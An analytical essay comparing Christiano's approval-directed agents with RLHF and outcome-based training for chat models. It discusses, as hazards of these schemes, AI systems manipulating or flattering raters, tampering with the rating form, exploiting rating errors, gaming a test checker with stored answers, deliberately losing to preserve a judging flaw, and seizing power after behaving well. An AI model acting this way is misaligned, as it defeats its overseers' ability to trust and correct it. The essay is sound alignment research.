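# Was RLHF chat training ever approval-directed design in the original sense?

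## The two schemes and the claim in dispute

An approval-directed agent is a proposed AI system that chooses each action by estimating how highly a human overseer would rate it after long consideration. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the idea forward in the 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. In 2017 he joined OpenAI and worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used RLHF to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and other laboratories trained their chat models similarly. Since 2024 they have also trained models by rewarding results that pass a check, such as a mathematics answer that matches the known one or a program that passes its tests.

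A simple reading of this history is that laboratories adopted approval-direction with chat models and dropped it when they began to reward results. That reading is correct only if RLHF, as they applied it to chat models, was approval-direction to begin with.

### A question and an answer

Suppose a user gives a chat model a short program for splitting a restaurant bill and asks why the total is wrong. The model replies with an explanation and a corrected program. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores, has standard terms for describing such an exchange.

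The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the example, the state is the user's message, the policy is the trained model and the action is the reply. Each token, or word fragment, in the reply could also count as a separate action, but chat training usually treats the full reply as one. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to what the policy did. An episode is one run from the first state to the last action. The horizon is the number of later steps that count when training scores an action.

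In its general form, reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the episode:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps that count, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards relative to earlier ones.

The horizon can change which reply is best. Say the model can either guess at the bug or ask the user which figure looks wrong. People like an immediate answer, so the guess gets a reward of 0.6 and the question 0.3. But the guess is often mistaken, so the model's next reply gets only 0.4 after the guess, compared with 0.9 after the question. The guess is therefore better if only the first step counts, but the question is better over two steps without discounting, with a total of 1.2 against 1.0. Counting both steps would also favour more manipulative replies,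 such as a first reply that flatters the user into rating the second one generously.

Training is myopic when only the current step's reward counts. Chat RLHF is usually myopic in this sense because, as Lambert explains, the prompts come from a fixed dataset and a reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Each episode is one prompt and one reply, so the sum of rewards is a single reward. Within a reply, though, every token is trained on the score of the finished text, so the opening words get credit for what follows them.

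### Approval-directed and goal-directed agents

For each available action, Christiano's agent estimates the rating that the overseer would give after ample thought. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

where $R(a)$ is the overseer's considered rating of action $a$. Mostly nobody ever gives the rating. The agent predicts it, and so the overseer in the prediction can have hours for a decision to which a real one would give seconds, along with assistants and powerful computers. Faced with the faulty bill program, an approval-directed chat model would run through possible replies and estimate what a careful person would think of each after an afternoon with the code.

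A goal-directed agent chooses actions for the states of the world they bring about. If its goal were a working bill program on the user's computer, it would favour whatever made that most likely. It might give the user a clear explanation, but it might also talk the user into handing over a password so that it could install the fix itself, since the goal gives it no reason not to.

Approval-direction limits how well an agent can perform, which Christiano illustrates with chess. An approval-directed player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, so unlike the best possible player, it never makes a brilliant move that the overseer would not appreciate even after long study. But Christiano also expected approval-direction to fail more mildly. An overseer who rated carelessly would get a half-hearted agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal could work against its users and hide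 the fact.

Christiano wanted the overseer to give the higher rating to whichever action he expects to turn out better, so an approval-directed agent can still end up very attentive to results, though only through the overseer's ratings. It differs from a goal-directed agent in that the overseer's view of those results determines which action it takes. Foresight approval is a rating that someone gives without seeing what the action led to, and hindsight approval is a rating given after seeing it. Christiano's essay lists hindsight among the resources that the imagined overseer may use, which makes it hard to equate approval-direction with foresight approval alone.

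### Two ways of training a chat model

Chat RLHF starts from a language model that developers have already taught to answer questions. The model produces several replies to a prompt, and people pick the one they prefer: of two explanations of the bill bug, perhaps the clearer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that learns from many such comparisons to predict how raters would receive a reply. Finally they adjust the policy so that its replies score well with the reward model, subject to a penalty for straying from where it started:

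$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The second measures how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimizing too hard for its score produces replies that exploit its mistakes. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) groups them with RLHF because both get their training signal from human preferences.

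In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a checker replaces the raters. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) defines the reward as the output of a deterministic procedure that returns 1 if the model's answer meets a fixed criterion of correctness and 0 otherwise. For the bill program, the checker could run the corrected code on twenty sample bills. The reward would then depend only on whether all twenty totals were right, no matter how clear or muddled the explanation was. A common algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

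When the model gives a single reply, rewarding results works like chat RLHF, with one prompt, one action and one score, except that the scorer is different. When the model works as an agent, the horizon is also longer. *ProCredit* (2026) describes tasks in which a model performs dozens of operations across several applications and success depends on the final state. A single score then covers the entire attempt, and each step gets credit or blame for the final outcome. Failed attempts all score zero, however much progress they made. The move to rewarding results can therefore involve two separate changes, a new scorer and a longer horizon, and a developer can make either without the other. For example, a checker can score a single answer, and human raters could score a long conversation as a whole.

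### The claim

The strongest form of the claim in dispute is that developers have given up approval-direction, along with whatever safety it offered. An approval-directed agent is supposed to take actions because its overseer would approve of them. On this view, chat models once learned from human approval of what they did. A person judged the reply itself, much as Christiano's overseer would, and nothing that happened afterwards affected the score. Developers now reward results, whatever steps led to them.

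This claim has considerable support. The resemblance between RLHF and the earlier proposal is not a coincidence. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 retrospective, Christiano described a basic strategy of having humans evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then training for highly rated actions. Practice has also changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls training on verifiable outcomes the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents, and *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes the field as having moved towards it from preference alignment. In August 2024, just before the first of the new reasoning models appeared, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the target of RLHF a proxy for "what looks good to humans", as opposed to the actual objective of solving problems, in remarks that the programmer Simon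 Willison reproduced.

"Given up" is still too strong. Lambert notes that reasoning models that learn from verifiable rewards still go through large amounts of RLHF. The 2026 text of his book, *RLHF Book Full Text*, describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, finished training its R1 reasoning model with a stage that mixed verifiable rewards and preference-based reward models.

Nobody seems to have made the full claim, either. Silver and Sutton (2025) come closest, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to rewards based on human "prejudgement", a form of foresight approval in which an expert judges an agent's action without seeing its effects, and they want rewards that measure those effects. But they do not mention approval-direction, and they do not want to exclude human feedback. They count a user's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, because the user has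 eaten the cake.

Otherwise the claim is at most implicit in arguments about safety. *o1 is a bad idea*, a 2024 post about OpenAI's first reasoning model, warns that its training rewards any pattern of reasoning that yields better answers. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* accepts RLHF that makes a model more helpful but raises concerns about reinforcement learning that makes it much more capable. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* predicts that the kind of agents Silver and Sutton want would be callously indifferent to people. None of these views requires believing that chat models were ever approval-directed. In the discussion below the o1 post, for instance, one participant fears that the industry is moving away from imitating humans, but imitating humans is different from seeking their approval.

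### Signal, optimum and model

Calling a chat model "guided by approval" is ambiguous. The phrase may describe the signal used in training, the policy that is optimal under that signal, or whatever actually guides the trained model. The disputed claim draws a conclusion about the model from evidence about the signal. That inference works only if all three match, and they often don't.

The signal is easiest to establish, at least where developers publish their methods. Either people compared two explanations of the bill bug, or a checker ran the code on twenty bills.

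The optimum is the policy that would score highest if training worked perfectly. It depends on both the signal and the horizon. In the choice between guessing and asking, the best reply changed with the horizon even though the ratings stayed the same. A scheme could therefore take its entire signal from human approval and still favour a policy that manages its raters over the course of a conversation. Christiano's agent would not do that, because it picks each action for the predicted rating of that action alone. A checker can also have unintended optima, since a program that recognises the twenty sample bills and returns stored totals scores as well as a correct one.

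What guides the trained model depends on the network itself. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its replies score well, and more than one kind of network could do that. One might predict what raters will think and choose accordingly. Another might have picked up habits that raters happened to like, such as explaining the bug before showing the code, without predicting anyone's opinion. Christiano pointed out in *Approval directed agents* (2014) that an agent which maximises reported approval in test cases need not do so in general, any more than humans reliably maximise their reproductive fitness. He later became more hopeful about producing approval-directed agents by this sort of training, but an agent's behaviour in test cases still doesn't establish what it maximises in general.

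A scheme can thus be approval-directed in one of these respects and not in another. In the network of likeable habits, the signal is approval and the optimum may well be the highest-rated reply, but approval plays no part in how the model chooses. A scheme can also use approval to choose actions without being trained on it. Christiano's essay describes a hypothetical system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Suppose that developers trained it only on whether its predictions came true, and no one rated its behaviour. They could still ask it to predict, for every available action, how good a person who understood the situation would judge that action to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, given a few hours to decide. A simple loop that takes the action with the highest expected rating would be an approval-directed agent, even though the system was trained only on checked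 outcomes.

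## What the original texts say an approval-directed agent is

Christiano published *Approval directed agents* on 1 December 2014 and reworked the idea for more than a year on a blog about AI control. The dates matter because a training method can satisfy one of his later versions and still fail the first. In *Recent AI safety work*, a post that introduced the 2014 essay to a wider audience, he mentioned that he was writing up a concrete architecture. That write-up is probably *Concrete approval-directed agents*, which is on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's copies of his blog posts are undated, but he most likely wrote this one in 2015, since he last edited the blog's index on 2 February 2016. In a paper on alignment research, Taylor and colleagues (2016) date *Abstract approval-direction* to 28 November 2015.

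### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano names the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Because Arthur acts on predictions of Hugh's ratings, Hugh can relax on the beach while overseeing many copies of Arthur. Arthur can also make billions of small decisions a second, each as if Hugh had thought about it in depth.

Christiano says Arthur's chess is limited to the lower of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. That limit holds if Hugh rates moves. If Hugh instead rates the program's choices about which lines of play to explore, he can endorse every choice and the program can still become a much stronger player than he is.

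A short companion essay, *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, defines an action's rating more exactly as what Hugh would say if, instead of letting Arthur take the action, someone asked him to rate it. While working out his answer, Hugh may consult another copy of Arthur, which he also oversees with Arthur's help. This lets a weak overseer supervise a slightly stronger agent, then use that agent to supervise a still stronger one.

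How Arthur makes the estimate depends on the tools its designers have. In the easiest case, the system can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. In a much harder case, it can only assign probabilities to exact mathematical statements, so the designers have to define Hugh's approval as an algorithm. Christiano was hesitant about his own attempts to do this. In the third case, the system learns from examples, which is the closest of the three to how developers train models today.

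In that version, Arthur has a probabilistic model of what its sensors will record and of what rating Hugh would enter for each action. At time $T$ it takes the action

$$a_T=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{approval}_T(a)\right]$$

The clock then moves forward one step and Arthur records its next observation. Hugh may at any point enter a value for $\mathrm{approval}_t(a')$, for any time $t$ and any action $a'$, including times long past and actions that Arthur never took. Arthur then updates its model.

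Christiano contrasts this design with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes the total reward it expects to receive. AIXI would manipulate Hugh's judgements if that brought more reward, whereas Arthur, he writes, "will make no effort" to do so. An example with invented numbers shows why the ratings of untaken actions matter here. Suppose Arthur can either do its job or tamper with the form on which Hugh enters ratings. On an intact form, Hugh would give 0.9 for doing the job and 0 for tampering. On a tampered form, the job would get 0 and tampering 1. An agent that maximizes only the next reward would still tamper, because it would get 1 for tampering and 0.9 for working. Arthur compares the ratings of both actions using the same belief about whether the form is intact. If it is 95% sure that the form will be intact, the job has an expected rating of 0.855 and tampering has 0.05, so it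 does the job.

This protection can fail. What Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now, so, as Christiano notes, Arthur's estimates depend on its predictions of its own behaviour. With these numbers, tampering gets the higher estimate once Arthur puts the chance that the form will be tampered with above about 47%, and Arthur could reach that belief by predicting that it will do the tampering. Christiano would not have wanted to use this version where the stakes were high.

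### The bridge and the boxes

An overseer can also go wrong by knowing more than the agent. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge, and it puts the chance of a collapse at 1%. It also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose that Hugh always gives a rating of 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to everything else. The expected ratings are then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\text{drive})]=0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0=0.99$$

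$$\mathbb{E}[R(\text{go around})]=0.99\times 0+0.01\times 1=0.01$$

and Arthur drives. It accepts a 1% chance of disaster to save a detour, because Hugh's ratings treat an unnecessary detour as being just as bad as a fall into the river.

Christiano suggests two repairs and thinks that Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate the decision by what Arthur knew, giving driving across a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. If a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.995, then driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur takes the detour. This works only if the detour is rated above 0.99, so with a rating of 0.98 Arthur would still drive.

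The first repair limits what the overseer needs to know, and the second puts the value of outcomes directly into the ratings. Christiano developed the first in *Abstract approval-direction*, which defines $V(a)$ as how good the overseer would judge action $a$ to be after reflection, and compares an agent that maximizes $V$ with one that maximizes a utility function over possible futures. Judging a whole future might require someone to become far wiser and settle questions that humanity has not yet settled, but he argues that to judge an action, the overseer needs to know everything that the AI system knows "and nothing more".

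Christiano gives the example of choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence makes box A 70% likely. An overseer who considers at least as much evidence, for at least as long, will also prefer box A, without having to find the diamond. An AI that predicts his verdict will then choose as well as one that predicts where the diamond is. "Long consideration" can therefore be fairly modest, as long as the overseer can learn everything relevant that the AI knows. Christiano called it a "big open question" whether the overseer can do so.

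### Approved reasoning

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and it might pursue goals internally to do so. For example, it might run a calculation because the result will help it predict Hugh. Arthur would then have goals after all. Christiano answered that Arthur's internal decisions could also be approval-directed. Arthur would then run the calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly.

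This would also help with Hugh's mistakes. In the faulty bill program example, suppose Hugh would give 0.9 to a correct fix with an honest explanation, but 0.95 to a few wrong fixes because their explanations are so neat. An agent that maximizes Hugh's rating will pick one of those wrong fixes if it finds one, and it is more likely to find one the more replies it considers. An agent with approved reasoning would have no reason to look for fixes that fool Hugh, since he would rate such a search badly. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano gives a more extreme case, a thought process that searches for unknown software flaws the agent could use to seize maximal approval, which Hugh would disapprove of however high a rating it led to.

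Christiano claimed only that an internally approval-directed agent "wouldn't try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings". Internal approval doesn't correct every error, and it wouldn't stop a wrong fix that Hugh and Arthur both believe is right.

An approval-directed agent cannot check every step for approval. A program moves data from one register to another because that is its next instruction, and checking whether Hugh approves would itself require moving data between registers. Christiano accepted that many steps would involve no reasoning about approval. They would come from fixed instructions or from simple heuristics that designers or a learning process had selected because they tend to produce approved actions. He pointed out that goal-directed systems work the same way at the lowest level, and that the two kinds of system would use the same heuristics in perhaps a majority of cases.

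Hugh may also approve of each part of an agent without approving of what the whole agent does. An agent built from parts he oversees may make decisions too subtle for him to understand, like the chess program whose search he approved step by step. Christiano considered this "a feature, not a bug", but such an agent can break the original rule that it take the action Hugh himself would rate highest.

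In *Abstract approval-direction* he considered two ways to organize an agent's internal decisions. Every decision could aim to raise $V(a)$ for the agent's final action, or each decision $i$ could have its own function $V_i$, which ranks the options for that step. He preferred the second, but by then he no longer thought the first was "really" problematic. He also noted that backpropagation, which uses a neural network's output errors to adjust its internal numbers, counts as a crude heuristic linking the $V_i$ to $V$. On that view nearly any system fits the second description, but he admitted that if the heuristic is too crude, the system may in effect be following the first.

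### Can a search from the outside find such an agent?

In 2014 Christiano thought that some approaches to AI probably could not produce approval-directed agents. His example was a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and tests their behaviour for signs of intelligence. Such a search might eventually find an agent as intelligent as a human, but its designers would have very crude control over how the agent used its intelligence. They could get some kind of goal-directed behaviour by selecting for it. Selecting for approval-direction would be harder, for three reasons:

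1. There is very little data on what people approve of.
2. The designers have no control over the agent's internal behaviour, which will probably be optimized for the goal of maximizing whatever measure of approval-direction they used in the search.
3. An agent that maximizes reported approval in test cases need not do so in general.

He added that the first and especially the third would also be problems for anyone who tried to find an agent with agreeable goals this way.

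Training a neural network on ratings differs in its mechanics from a search of this kind. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes small changes to one network rather than trying out complete agents and keeping the best. It uses the network's internal numbers to work out which changes will help, but a change counts as helpful only if it improves the output. Christiano made this point in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, writing that gradient ascent and trial and error work backwards from the desired output, so in some sense they inherently optimize external behaviour. He also wrote of using reinforcement learners "as black boxes", and asked whether anyone could change the training process so that feedback would adjust internal processes as well.

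So the second and third reasons apply to a network trained on ratings, but the first is now much weaker. Christiano gave an argument for this in *Learn policies or goals?*, where he imagined an agent trying to earn the approval of aliens. It could watch the aliens' behavior, infer what they seem to want and help them get it. It would then need only enough approval data to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes. A language model that has read a large amount of human writing is in roughly this position before anyone rates its replies.

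Christiano later changed his conclusion as well. He added a note to the 2014 essay saying that he no longer agreed with the passage. The note evidently dates from 2016 or earlier, because in it he looks forward to publishing further work by the end of that year. He now felt that powerful black-box search, "or stochastic gradient descent", could probably produce approval-directed agents, and his priority was to handle that setting or understand exactly what stood in the way. He grouped gradient descent with black-box search, so he had come to accept that kind of method while counting neural network training as an example of it. He didn't answer the three reasons one by one. Anyone who calls a network approval-directed because of how developers trained it is relying on the revised view, since the 2014 view would require them to look inside the network.

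### The version that someone could program

*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a system that, according to Christiano, corresponds to "code we could literally write today". It takes for granted a powerful algorithm for reinforcement learning in separate episodes, or rounds, and it uses two learners. A proposes actions, and B decides whether to challenge them. Whenever the system has to act, it goes through these steps:

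1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability the system takes it at once and moves on.
2. In the other 1% of cases, B sees the proposal and decides whether to challenge it. If B doesn't, the system takes the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If B challenges, the system asks the overseer to score both the proposed action and the challenge.
4. The overseer can start up further approval-directed agents to help. These helpers work by the same steps but never skip the second one, so every action of theirs is open to challenge.
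5. The overseer gives A a payoff of +1 or −1, depending on whether the proposal seems good, and gives B +1 or −1, depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system discards the proposal, takes no action and asks A for a new one.

Over a million actions, about 10,000 would reach B. If B challenged one in twenty of those, the overseer would score 500. B's payoffs tell it when to speak up. If $p$ is the chance that the overseer will agree with a challenge, the expected payoff from challenging is

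$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1$$

which is better than the 0 for silence only if $p$ is above one half. A gets a payoff only when the overseer reviews its proposal, and unscored rounds don't enter the labelled training data. A therefore learns to act as if the overseer were going to score every proposal.

Christiano had described the idea behind random review in *Human in counterfactual loop*. The system consults a person on perhaps 0.001% of decisions, and on the rest it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. The predictor learns from the real consultations. Since the answer can arrive long after the decision, the person can take hours over a choice that the machine made in seconds.

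The concrete version doesn't require an explicit prediction. Training adjusts the learner, A, until its proposals score well. Unlike Arthur, A doesn't have to loop over actions and estimate a rating for each, but Christiano still called it an approval-directed agent. Approval-direction therefore included reinforcement learning on human scores years before anyone trained ChatGPT.

Christiano called it "critical" that the overseer use additional agents, or helpers, to find and weigh possible faults in A's proposal. The scheme rests on three hopes. The first is that AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them. He admitted this was a lot to ask, since it is much easier to train a system to fly a drone by its overall performance than to train it to explain why a particular motor command was right. The second is that an overseer with helpers can judge the explanations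 as if she were as smart as the helpers. The third is that A cannot learn to undermine the review, for instance by proposing something that would distort the overseer's judgement as soon as she read it.

Christiano was less confident in the last of these. An earlier draft passed the learners' outputs through a slightly less intelligent filter before the overseer saw them. He removed the filter when he realized that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, and commented that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

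### How much consequences may count

In the steps as written, the overseer gives foresight approval. She scores a description of the action, and the system then discards the action. This protects her, because an action that nobody carries out can affect its own score only through its description. Christiano wrote in *Abstract approval-direction* that incentives to manipulate the reward operate only when a person views the action, but that viewing it might still be enough to distort her judgement.

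Elsewhere the texts allow approval based on hindsight. The 2014 essay lets the imagined Hugh use it, and in the version learned from examples he can enter his ratings retroactively. *Concrete approval-directed agents* goes further. Christiano wrote that when direct feedback on a task is available, the overseer can let the AI do the task and then score its performance. For the bill program, she could run the corrected code and look at the totals. Researchers in 2025 adopted the rule that approval must not depend on observed consequences, which is stricter than anything Christiano required.

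He warned that a demonstration may give the AI a chance to interfere with the evaluation, because once the action really happens, its effects can reach the person who scores it. He also thought demonstrations were of little use when a task takes very long or when a human can't tell whether it succeeded. He therefore treated letting the task run as a convenience for easy cases and designed the explanations and helpers for the others.

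Christiano also had no sharp way to separate approval of an action from approval of its results. In a later essay on "act-based" agents, his name for systems that serve a user's short-term preferences, he returned to the example of chess. A player can have preferences about the steps of thought that produce a move, the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (not losing the bishop), the result of the game and the fulfilling life that might follow from winning. Christiano placed approval-directed agents towards the narrow end of this range but admitted that it was "not entirely clear what the key difference is".

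An approval-directed agent can even reason about goals. The agent that works out what the aliens want does so to earn approval, and it can depart from those goals if it predicts that the aliens would object.

If an overseer runs the code on twenty sample bills and gives +1 whenever all the totals are right, she produces the same scores as an automatic checker, and her approval adds nothing to the test. But she doesn't have to follow the test result, so she could give −1 to a program that had only stored the twenty answers.

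### The five conditions

Three conditions for approval-direction come from the wording of the 2014 decision rule. The overseer, Hugh, rates "each action", and he rates it as if he "considered it at length". The agent, Arthur, chooses by predicted rating, taking the action with "the highest expected rating". The passage on learning from examples adds a fourth condition, that the agent does not act to gain later ratings. Arthur there maximizes approval at the present step and makes no effort to manipulate Hugh. The passage on internal decisions adds a fifth, that the agent's internal reasoning is also of a kind the overseer approves.

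The strict reading uses all five as Christiano stated them in 2014, while the broad reading also includes what he later called approval-direction.

| Condition | Strict reading (2014) | Broad reading (about 2015 onwards) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are what is rated | Hugh rates each available action | Kept; the action can be a whole task that the overseer lets run |
| The rating is a considered one | What Hugh would say after hours or more, with any help he needs | Kept, but limited to reviews that real people with AI helpers can carry out |
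| The agent chooses by predicted rating | Arthur estimates a rating for every action and takes the highest | Relaxed; training on ratings can take the place of an explicit estimate |
| The agent does not act to gain later ratings | Arthur maximizes present approval and has no incentive to influence the rater | Kept as a short horizon; the learner maximizes each round's score separately |
| Internal reasoning is approved | Arthur takes internal steps because Hugh would approve of them | An aim for research, no longer a requirement |

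The fifth condition is the least clearly part of the definition, because an agent could follow the 2014 rule exactly and still have goal-directed machinery inside it. But Christiano used internal approval to answer the objection that Arthur would have goals after all, and he listed whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could do without internal goals as probably the most important question for further work. An agent that meets only the first four conditions might still search for errors in Hugh's ratings, which removes much of the reason for wanting approval-direction.

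The third condition is harder to apply, even on the strict reading, because the 2014 essay lets Arthur act on heuristics that training selected for producing approved actions. But a chat model that had only a set of likeable habits would not qualify. Christiano was explaining how an agent that decides by approval could take some low-level steps without considering approval, and he expected the agent to keep refining its heuristics according to what the user approves of. A model with only habits has no higher-level, approval-based decision process to refine them.

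This objection matters less on the broad reading, which an early comment by Christiano supports. When a commenter on *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur would differ from a computer simulation of Hugh, Christiano replied that approval-direction is "just an objective for your system", which the system can satisfy to varying degrees. If so, a network that training has pushed towards highly rated actions is a better or worse approval-directed agent, whatever happens inside it. The strategy Christiano described in his 2023 retrospective on RLHF fits this reading much better than the strict one.

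The fourth condition changed more than the table shows. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, Christiano assumed a learner that maximizes its performance in each episode independently, and he acknowledged that this looked optimistic. He defended the assumption in *Challenges for safe AI from RL* with a test. Developers could stage arguments in which one side has more time and information but has to defend an obviously false claim. If the agent defending the claim won, they could find and correct a flaw in the judging. A far-sighted agent might lose on purpose to save the flaw for a more valuable occasion. Christiano argued that a good episodic learner would not, because if it gave up reward this way too often, a simple modification would significantly increase its total reward, so it would not be a good learner.

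But an agent with a short horizon can still tamper with the rating form within a single step. Arthur avoids this by comparing the ratings of taken and untaken actions under the same beliefs. The concrete version mostly avoids it by discarding every action that the overseer scores. A scheme with only the short horizon meets the fourth condition on the broad reading but not on the strict one.

The second condition is demanding on both readings. By November 2015 Christiano had given up very long imagined reflection, at least for systems that learn from real ratings, and was thinking of interactions between people and AI systems that might last a week, which is still a lot of effort for one rating. The broad reading allows training to replace Arthur's predictions and doesn't specify how the model works internally, but it still requires an overseer with enough time and help to find the flaws in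 an answer that looks good.

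## How the proposal's author and later writers classified RLHF

By 2016 Christiano had come to think that training on human ratings could probably produce an approval-directed agent, so it matters whether he saw RLHF as training of that kind. He proposed approval-direction and later led much of the early work on RLHF, so he is the best source on how they are related. His statements can establish what he was trying to build and how he used his terms, but not what a trained network computes when it picks a reply. They are also weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before its release, and a separate team adapted RLHF for products.

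### Christiano's account of his own work

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, to answer critics who thought the research had done more harm than good. He had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have humans, perhaps with AI assistance, rate actions by their expected consequences, and then to train the AI on those ratings.

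This is close to the broad version of approval-direction. But Christiano expected simple versions of the strategy to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model could behave well until it had a chance to seize power, then do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He looked for remedies in adversarial training, which searches for situations where a model misbehaves, and in iterated amplification, where a human works with copies of the current model to train a better one.

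In 2017 Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018, and then a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He later judged both timelines about 2.5 times too optimistic. His colleague Geoffrey Irving also wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it, by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that RLHF was very simple compared with many things and "a step in some progression", possibly not the last.

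Christiano dates his first post on the topic to 2015. This is probably Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, which considers how to train a system to make decisions that a human would evaluate favourably, rather than to imitate human decisions. That fits his recollection that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. The other obvious candidate is *Concrete approval-directed agents*. If he meant that one, he was counting an approval-directed design as the beginning of RLHF. Either way, he did not count the original essay of December 2014.

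The retrospective never mentions approval-directed agents, and Christiano doesn't seem to have called chat RLHF approval-directed anywhere else. This is some evidence that he didn't classify it that way, because he was defending RLHF as a contribution to safety, and it would have helped his case to say that it put his best-known safety proposal into practice. He made the more modest claim that RLHF shared its technical ingredients with more complex proposals, especially learning a reward from an expensive overseer.

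Early RLHF work did use the word "approve". OpenAI's 2017 *Learning from human preferences* showed agents playing Atari games beside a bar with each agent's prediction of "how much a human evaluator would approve" of its current behaviour. But those agents were ordinary reinforcement learners that maximized the sum of predicted approval over many steps of a game, which Arthur would not do.

Christiano also wrote, in the discussion under his retrospective, that ChatGPT would have had a very similar impact if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues instead of RLHF. In a footnote he added later, he wrote that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with the methods developers would otherwise have used. If he is right, a chat model may owe much of its agreeable behaviour to imitation, and people's approval of its replies is poor evidence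 that approval guides it.

### What he wanted to add

In a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, Christiano described how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems. Developers would use supervisor systems to help them evaluate a random sample of a planning system's decisions. If this worked well enough, any action that the planner knew people would dislike on reflection would predictably get a low reward. Rewards would then rank actions by how good they were, and training would select a model that was trying to produce good actions.

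The planner and the supervisor would share a network and see the same data. In effect, humans with assistance would evaluate the consequences of the planner's plans and the accuracy of the supervisor's answers, and these evaluations would serve as the two rewards. If a plan included using an outside tool, the supervisor could give that step a low reward for being too risky.

This is recognisably the system from *Concrete approval-directed agents*, with its random reviews and its helpers for the overseer. Christiano named two main ways it could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the model might earn high rewards only as a means to some long-term aim of its own. The supervisors were meant to deal with bad evaluations. Basic chat RLHF has no supervisors, so it lacks the part of the design meant to make its ratings trustworthy.

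Christiano gave a more precise definition in an online exchange in 2023. In what he called process-based reinforcement learning, the reward for an action depends on an overseer's evaluation of it, not on what happens when the system carries it out. The overseer may first read a justification or a debate about the action, or talk to AI assistants. Christiano thought this was about as risky as imitation learning and might produce more capable systems. But he did not want to rule out rewards for results, and expected that developers would ultimately want to use outcomes "in relatively safe ways".

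The person he was debating wanted a stricter definition. If an overseer discusses a proposed product launch with a group of people and AI assistants, the proposal has consequences in that conversation before anyone launches the product. For example, it could mislead the group.

This objection matters especially for chat models, because they act mainly through people reading what they write. Suppose a rater reads an explanation of the bug in the bill program and scores it without running the corrected code. The training is process-based in the sense that the score doesn't depend on whether the code works. But the score does depend on how the explanation affected the rater, and persuading a reader is one of the main things an explanation does. Christiano's definition therefore covers much of chat RLHF only if the effect on the rater doesn't count as a consequence.

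The term "process-based" can also mislead. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he first took it to mean a limit on hidden reasoning. He later concluded that, in the version favoured by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, an AI could think for five hours in a way no human could follow and then propose sending an email. This would still qualify as long as the AI had no contact with the outside world while thinking and the auditors scored the proposal without carrying it out. MONA, a training method from 2025, adopts the same rule about consequences.

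Byrnes accepts that such audits would teach the AI to propose steps that look better than they are, but he also accepts Karnofsky's reply that this is not the sort of habit that leads to an AI catastrophe. In any case, a scheme can keep consequences out of the reward without anyone approving of how the model reasons.

### Hubinger's separate entries

In May 2020, before anyone had released an RLHF chat product, Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* listed approval-based amplification separately from two kinds of reward modelling. Hubinger defines $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ as a human who answers a question with the help of a model $M$. In approval-based amplification, developers train $M$ to maximize the approval of $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. Each output gets its own approval score, so the reward covers a single step.

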